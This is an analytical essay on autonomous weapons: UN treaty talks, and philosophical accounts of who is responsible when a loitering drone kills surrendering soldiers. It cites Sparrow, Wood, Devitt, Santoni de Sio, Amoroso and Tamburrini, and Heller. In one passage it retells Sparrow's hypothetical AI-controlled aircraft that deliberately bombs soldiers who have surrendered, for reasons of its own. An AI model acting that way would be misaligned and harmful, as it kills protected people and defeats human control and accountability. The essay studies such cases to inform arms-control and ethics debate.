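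In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations mainly argue that armies are already testing and deploying these weapons and that rules will be harder to agree on once the weapons are part of military practice. They also warn of unlawful killings and weaker accountability. They asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year. The history of loitering munitions gives their main argument some support, since Bode and Watts found that accepted practice had shifted without states ever discussing it.

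The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Earlier American statements suggest some of the reasons for the US position. In 2020 the United States told the UN talks that armed forces had used autonomous functions for decades, and its "appropriate levels" standard is based on the view that no single level of control suits every weapon. Russia has long maintained in these talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

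The Pentagon already imposes limits of time and area on its own weapons, so the United States probably does not oppose such limits in themselves. A treaty, however, would stop the Pentagon from rewriting them at will, and might impose a definition that covers missiles it now treats as semi-autonomous. Whether these are good reasons to oppose a treaty depends on how stable the national policy is. The president ordered a rewrite of the directive five months before the conference, so the directive is a weaker guarantee than its supporters might like.

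Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and for restrictions on the rest.

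Both descriptions are fair. The experts previously had to list elements and now have to produce an instrument, which is real progress. But the convention works by consensus, so the states that kept the word "negotiate" out of the mandate can also block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Enough states would probably support it, but the United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty and would have little reason to join this one.

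## Whether limits set before launch are enough for responsibility

American policy and the Geneva draft both limit how long and how widely an autonomous weapon may search. An investigator can learn from these limits who released the weapon and on what terms. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that person can fairly be held responsible for a killing they did not choose and could not stop.

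An invented case helps to compare their views. A commander launches a drone with no radio link, set to find and destroy artillery for six hours within an area of 20 square kilometres. In the fourth hour it finds a gun whose crew has stopped firing, raised a white cloth and stepped into the open to wait for enemy infantry. The drone's software recognises guns but not surrender, so it attacks and kills the crew. The law of war forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered. The gun is still a lawful target, so a human attacker who saw the cloth would probably wait for the crew to walk away before destroying it.

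### Sparrow's argument that nobody may be responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow also used an example about surrender in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by a very advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they have surrendered and kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the machine does it.

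His argument has six steps:

1. A side fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. It is therefore wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer for them.
3. The programmers cannot fairly answer if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
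4. The commander cannot fairly answer, because his orders influence what the weapon does without determining it.
5. The machine cannot answer, because punishment requires a being that can suffer.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He writes that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone accepting responsibility, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, so a single death for which no one is to blame does not make a weapon unacceptable.

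The fourth step is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, because he took that risk when he fired. The same would be true of an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But armies expect smart weapons to be more reliable than shells, so Sparrow thinks autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. He thinks the commander stops being responsible when the machine really chooses its own targets, though he admits the nature of this ability remains "somewhat mysterious".

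Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to answer for them. The comparison arguably supports holding the commander responsible. If a commander gives a ten-year-old a rifle and sends him into a village, most people would blame the commander all the more because the child cannot bear the blame. Sparrow objects that this punishes the commander for acts he did not control. But the commander did control whether to send the child, and a court could punish him for that without pretending he had picked each victim.

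### Which weapons the argument covers

Sparrow's argument does not cover weapons whose target a person chose, such as the Tomahawk, the Harop or a drone that keeps flying toward a marked truck. He says that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He also treats the autonomous weapons of his time, including one that searched for tanks by sound, as similar to artillery. The Harpy and CAPTOR, which compare signals with a stored list, seem to belong in the same group.

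Drones that use trained recognition software to search for trucks or soldiers come closer to Sparrow's imagined aircraft, because even their developers may not know which objects the software will misidentify. If the report of the Bakhmut test is true, the quadcopters used there are the closest example so far. But nothing published suggests that they had goals of their own or revised them in flight, as Sparrow's aircraft does.

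Sparrow also condemns anti-personnel mines because, he argues, nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, because a mine has no autonomy. If it is wrong to leave the choice of victim to chance, the objection should also apply to a Harpy, because nobody chooses which radar it hits. He could reply that the Harpy's victims are nearly always military, but that concerns how good the target description is, not whether anyone is responsible.

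The drone in the invented case kills the crew because it cannot recognise surrender, not because it has decided to kill prisoners. By Sparrow's own reasoning, the commander should be held responsible for this attack as he would be for firing a shell. Sparrow would ask him not to launch the drone only if it could really choose.

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expected armies to drop the requirement because combat was getting faster and an enemy could attack the weapon's radio link. Jamming in Ukraine has confirmed his prediction about the radio link.

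### Wood's thermostat

Much of the later debate has been about "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group wanted people to have such control over each attack. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, calls this requirement a ban in disguise. He argues that it would prohibit every off-the-loop weapon, including missile defences that few people object to.

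Wood's alternative starts with a thermostat that he sets to 72°F (22°C) in his office. It turns the heating on and off without his input, but he still controls the temperature. He then imagines a smarter model that learns how warm he feels. He wears a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague may fall ill. Wood argues that he still controls the thermostat, even if he could only adjust it early that morning, but has failed in his duty to think of his colleague.

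He calls a machine used in this way a "will-extending" system. The user decides on an outcome, understands the machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and sets limits that rule out most other outcomes. For a weapon, there are three kinds of limit:

- The weapon's equipment. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away.
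- The place and time of the mission. If an anti-tank weapon confuses tanks with farm machinery, the commander can keep it away from farmland or send it at night.
- The target description. The commander can require radar, sound and ground vibration all to match before the weapon attacks, raise the level of confidence it needs, or load a list of markings it must not strike.

Wood adds the conditions that the user must be competent and act in good faith, and that the weapon must not learn during the mission. He does not claim that every attack under these conditions is permissible. In his view, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but uses that control criminally.

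On Wood's view, the commander is responsible for what happens to the surrendering crew. The commander wanted to destroy the guns in that area and sent a machine that would do so. He was required to know that the drone could not recognise surrender and to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Wood compares this kind of decision to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting. The soldier knows that civilians might be inside, and he still controls the grenade if they are.

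The risk depends on the state of the enemy. Suppose that one gun crew in 200 is surrendering when a drone finds it. If 100 drones each find a gun, the chance that at least one attacks a surrendering crew is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. If the enemy's front is collapsing and one crew in ten is surrendering, the chance is 65% with only ten drones. The area, time limit and target description could be identical in both cases. The commander therefore also has to consider whether the enemy is likely to surrender within six hours and, if so, shorten or cancel the mission.

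### Control without fault

The thermostat example shows that control can continue after the final chance to intervene, but not that someone is always at fault for the result. Wood's office worker is to blame because he knew his colleague was coming. If the colleague had turned up unannounced, the worker would have had just as much control over the thermostat but would have done nothing wrong.

Likewise, if the commander had good reason to think that the enemy would fight on, had tested the drone, and had kept its mission short, he controlled the drone and is not to blame for the deaths. Wood accepts this outcome because it can happen with any weapon. Sparrow accepts it for accidents, but not for a weapon whose nature makes this outcome typical. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how often each weapon kills the wrong people after its user has done everything right.

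An officer could also agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the drone does. This would give victims' relatives someone to hold responsible and give the officer a strong reason to be careful. But the promise would not make him guilty, and convicting a careful officer because of it would be what Sparrow calls unfair.

Wood is more worried about what he calls "will-offloading" systems. His main example is software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. A person formally makes every decision, but they see the machine's recommendation before forming a view and may come to trust it more than their own judgment. Wood argues that someone who simply defers to the machine has no meaningful control, even if they press the button each time.

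This distinction describes the misplaced trust in Maven before the Minab strike better than the usual labels for autonomy do. But it depends on how people use a system, so it cannot sort weapons into safe and unsafe kinds. For example, if the commander in the invented case had accepted his search area and time limit from a planning program without looking at a map, the drone would be extending a decision he had never really made.

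### Devitt's advance control directives

Wood requires the commander to understand the weapon but says little about how an army could ensure this. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" that would state what an autonomous system may do while nobody can reach it. It is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to speak for themselves.

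Devitt wants people to make the difficult decisions when they have time to think. A machine may act too fast for them to follow, or do so little for hours that they stop paying attention. In a simulation, planners can slow down the fast events and speed up the slow ones. Preparing a directive would involve roughly these steps:

1. Staff collect what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather.
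2. They build a simulation of the area and the weapon.
3. The commander works through possible situations with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making.
4. They compare different ways to achieve the aim.
5. They decide what the weapon may do and what conditions must trigger it.
6. They set out the sequence of actions for the mission.
7. They write the orders in a form the weapon can use and test whether it carries them out as intended.
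8. They adjust the limits after seeing the results.

The commander then signs the directive, which describes the weapon, its permitted missions, the commander's goals and the risks he will accept. It also separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. During the mission, the weapon compares what it senses with the situations in the directive, acts within the directive's limits and keeps a record for later review.

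For the artillery drone, the simulation could skip the empty hours and show the commander a hundred encounters with guns in an afternoon. Surrender is common enough in war that planners should include it in the simulation. They would then find that forbidding the drone to attack a gun with people near it would protect almost every gun, because a crew stands near its gun to load it as well as to surrender.

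A better rule might allow the drone to attack only a gun that has fired within the last two minutes. Few crews fire and then surrender that quickly, so the drone would rarely attack a crew that had surrendered, even though it still would not recognise surrender. If the area is a circle, its radius is about 2.5 km, and a drone circling near the centre at 100 km/h could reach the edge in about 90 seconds. The rule would therefore be workable, although guns that stayed silent would escape.

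If the drone killed the crew anyway, an investigator could check the directive to see whether anyone had considered surrender and what they had decided. A directive that never mentions it would be good evidence of negligence. Devitt also argues that a commander cannot be morally responsible if others gave him only part of the facts to suit their own purposes. If the manufacturer knew that the drone could mistake another gun's sound for that of the gun in front of it and didn't disclose this, much of the blame would shift to the manufacturer.

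Devitt cites some evidence that advance care directives have helped, for instance with dementia patients, but acknowledges a great deal of evidence that they do not improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and it is hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth beforehand. She thinks machines may be easier to plan for because they can be restricted to a few functions and will not change their minds. But the enemy can still change his mind. A doctor can also ask what the patient would have wanted when a directive does not fit the situation, whereas the drone can only apply the rule or stop.

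The comparison also fails because a patient signs to accept risks to his own body, while the commander is accepting risks to other people. Devitt replies that the commander also takes a risk, since he may face legal consequences and lasting distress. That gives him a reason to be careful, but it doesn't mean the soldiers have consented. The directive works better as a record of what a named person knew and accepted than as a kind of consent. Even then, signing can become a formality if a commander signs fifty directives in a morning.

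### The demand that the system respond to human reasons

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set a stricter standard. They extend the idea of guidance control, or acting in response to reasons, from people to machines. Their account has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
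- Tracing: it must always be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who designed or operated it. As Wood quotes the condition, that person must also have a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

The artillery drone can meet the tracing condition, because the commander knew what it would do and why that was risky. But it fails the tracking condition, because it could not respond to the commander's decisive moral reason not to kill people who had surrendered, or to the relevant fact of the white cloth. On this view, the commander should not launch the drone unless it can take account of surrender. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons in general are likely to fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to all the morally relevant features of their surroundings.

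Wood objects that the law does not require a weapon to respond to reasons. Neither a thermostat nor a grenade can understand its user's reasons. This objection is hard to answer if the tracking condition applies to the weapon alone, because artillery would fail it too.

A defender could answer that the tracking condition applies to the whole system of people, rules and machines. A forward observer can respond to a white cloth even though a shell cannot, and the shell lands so soon after the order to fire that little can change in between. With the drone, nobody can respond for up to six hours. On this reading, the condition becomes harder to meet as the time between decision and effect grows, and armies can meet it by shortening that time or by keeping a person in contact.

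The two-minute rule partly meets this requirement. The planners based the rule on their reason for sparing surrendering soldiers, so the drone responds to that reason indirectly, through the sound of firing. It will respond wrongly when that sound is a misleading sign of whether soldiers are surrendering, as when a crew fires its last round and immediately gives up.

### Five levels of shared control

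In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose a scheme for deciding when a person must take part. They argue that human control must prevent unlawful harm when a weapon goes wrong, ensure that somebody can be accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. Their scheme adapts five levels of human control from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The last column of the table applies each level to the artillery drone.

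| Level | Division of work | At the surrendering crew's gun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An operator finds the gun on video and decides |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Software marks three guns and the operator picks one or none |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Software proposes this gun and the operator answers yes or no |
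| 4 | Software attacks unless a person overrides it | The attack goes ahead unless the operator notices the cloth in time |
| 5 | Software attacks within the goals of the mission | The attack goes ahead |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. Countries could agree on exceptions based on what a weapon attacks, where, and how it works. Level 3 could be enough for targets that people had mapped in advance, or in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas. Level 4 would be acceptable only for defence, for example against incoming rockets. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would always be a strong reason for a higher level of human control.

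The artillery drone loiters for six hours and attacks guns with people around them, so it would need Level 1 or 2. Even in an empty desert, Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to check for anyone who had surrendered or was too badly wounded to fight. The drone therefore could not attack unless the commander had a working video link and a trained operator. This would probably save the crew, because the operator could recognise a white cloth, which the software cannot. The operator would have the kind of independent information that the Patriot crews lacked.

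The drawback is that a jammer beside the gun would protect it, and the gun might go on to kill people whom the drone could have saved. Amoroso and Tamburrini take military needs into account only where human control can still serve its three functions, which it could not do for this drone without the link.

They reject the view, which they attribute to the Dutch government, that control at the planning stage is enough, but they make an exception for limits so tight that people have in effect made the targeting decision. Several missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves are at Level 1, because a person chose those tanks. They are less sure about Brimstone, a British missile that could search for targets inside a "kill box". It does not loiter, so the user must believe that targets are already there, but no person picks them. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version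 that let a person select the target, because the original was incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. This shows that at least one military found a bounded search unacceptable in a war among civilians, though not that it would object to one in an artillery duel.

Amoroso and Tamburrini differ most sharply from Wood on Level 2, which they rank among the safest arrangements. Wood's main example of will-offloading is software that suggests targets to a person, and evidence from Patriot and from experiments on automation bias gives Wood some support. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect such bias and would require training against it, along with software that can explain its suggestions, though they admit that much of the technology of 2019 could not do this. An operator with one gun on his screen and hours to wait is in a good position to disagree with the software, unlike an analyst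 with a thousand suggestions and a deadline.

### What a shell does not do

The demand for a human decision assumes that the human will decide well. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his anger, while real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

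His description of soldiers is convincing, and a frightened or vengeful soldier might well have shot the gun crew. The prediction about machines is not evidence about any particular drone, and this one cannot recognise surrender at all. Still, the fair comparison is with whatever the commander would otherwise have used, often his own artillery, whose gunners are too far away to see a white cloth. The gunners do have one advantage over the drone, because they usually fire back at a gun that has just fired, when its crew is unlikely to be surrendering.

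Heller also answers the complaint that machines make killing too remote. High-altitude bombers, snipers and drone pilots already kill from relative safety. He cites studies in which drone crews suffer less post-traumatic stress than soldiers in close combat, and quotes a drone pilot who compared the work to a video game. If killing were ethical only when the killer risked his life, most modern warfare would be unethical. This answers the complaint about distance well, but it does little to show that the limits a commander sets before launch are enough, because a drone pilot can watch the person he is about to kill and hold his fire, however little he feels.

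The ICRC raises a third objection, that the user of an autonomous weapon arguably does not apply his intent to each attack because he doesn't choose each target. Heller replies that armies have accepted this for decades. A Mark 46 torpedo, dropped from a helicopter after a sonar contact, attacks any submarine it finds within range. Gunners fire barrages across an area instead of aiming at one target. In his view, autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so they do not "decide" anything.

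Sparrow has partly accepted this description. His *Robots and respect* (2016) turned from responsibility to the respect that a soldier owes his enemy, but in a passage that Heller quotes, he allows that one might see a robot as "a tool by which one person attempts to kill another". A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted weapons is illusory.

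The precedents are weaker than they look. The submarine precedent involves little risk to civilians because few of them travel by submarine. As Heller himself explains, a barrage rests on the presumption that anything in the area is a legitimate target. Gunners can check that presumption for a small area over a few minutes much more easily than a commander can for 20 square kilometres over six hours.

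The drone also differs from a shell in selecting its targets, which changes who is in danger. Suppose a shell kills within 50 metres and lands at a random point in the commander's area. Its chance of killing a particular gun crew is about 1 in 2,500. If the drone finds three out of four guns and attacks each one it finds, the crew's chance of dying is about 75%. A family in a farmhouse faces the same 1-in-2,500 risk from the shell but hardly any from a drone that recognises guns reliably. Target selection therefore protects people who are not near anything resembling a target and greatly increases the danger to those who are, including soldiers who have surrendered beside their gun.

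This is a reason to set stricter limits on the drone than on the shell, but it does not make the commander less responsible. A shell may hit a surrendering crew by bad luck, but a drone that cannot recognise surrender will attack every such crew that meets its other conditions. A test with a few people standing beside a gun with their hands raised would reveal this before the first mission. The developer is to blame if they skipped the test, and the commander is to blame if they knew the result and launched while the enemy was surrendering. Sparrow's worry still applies to mistakes that no reasonable test would have found, which are more likely when software has learned its target description from examples than when it uses a list of radar frequencies.
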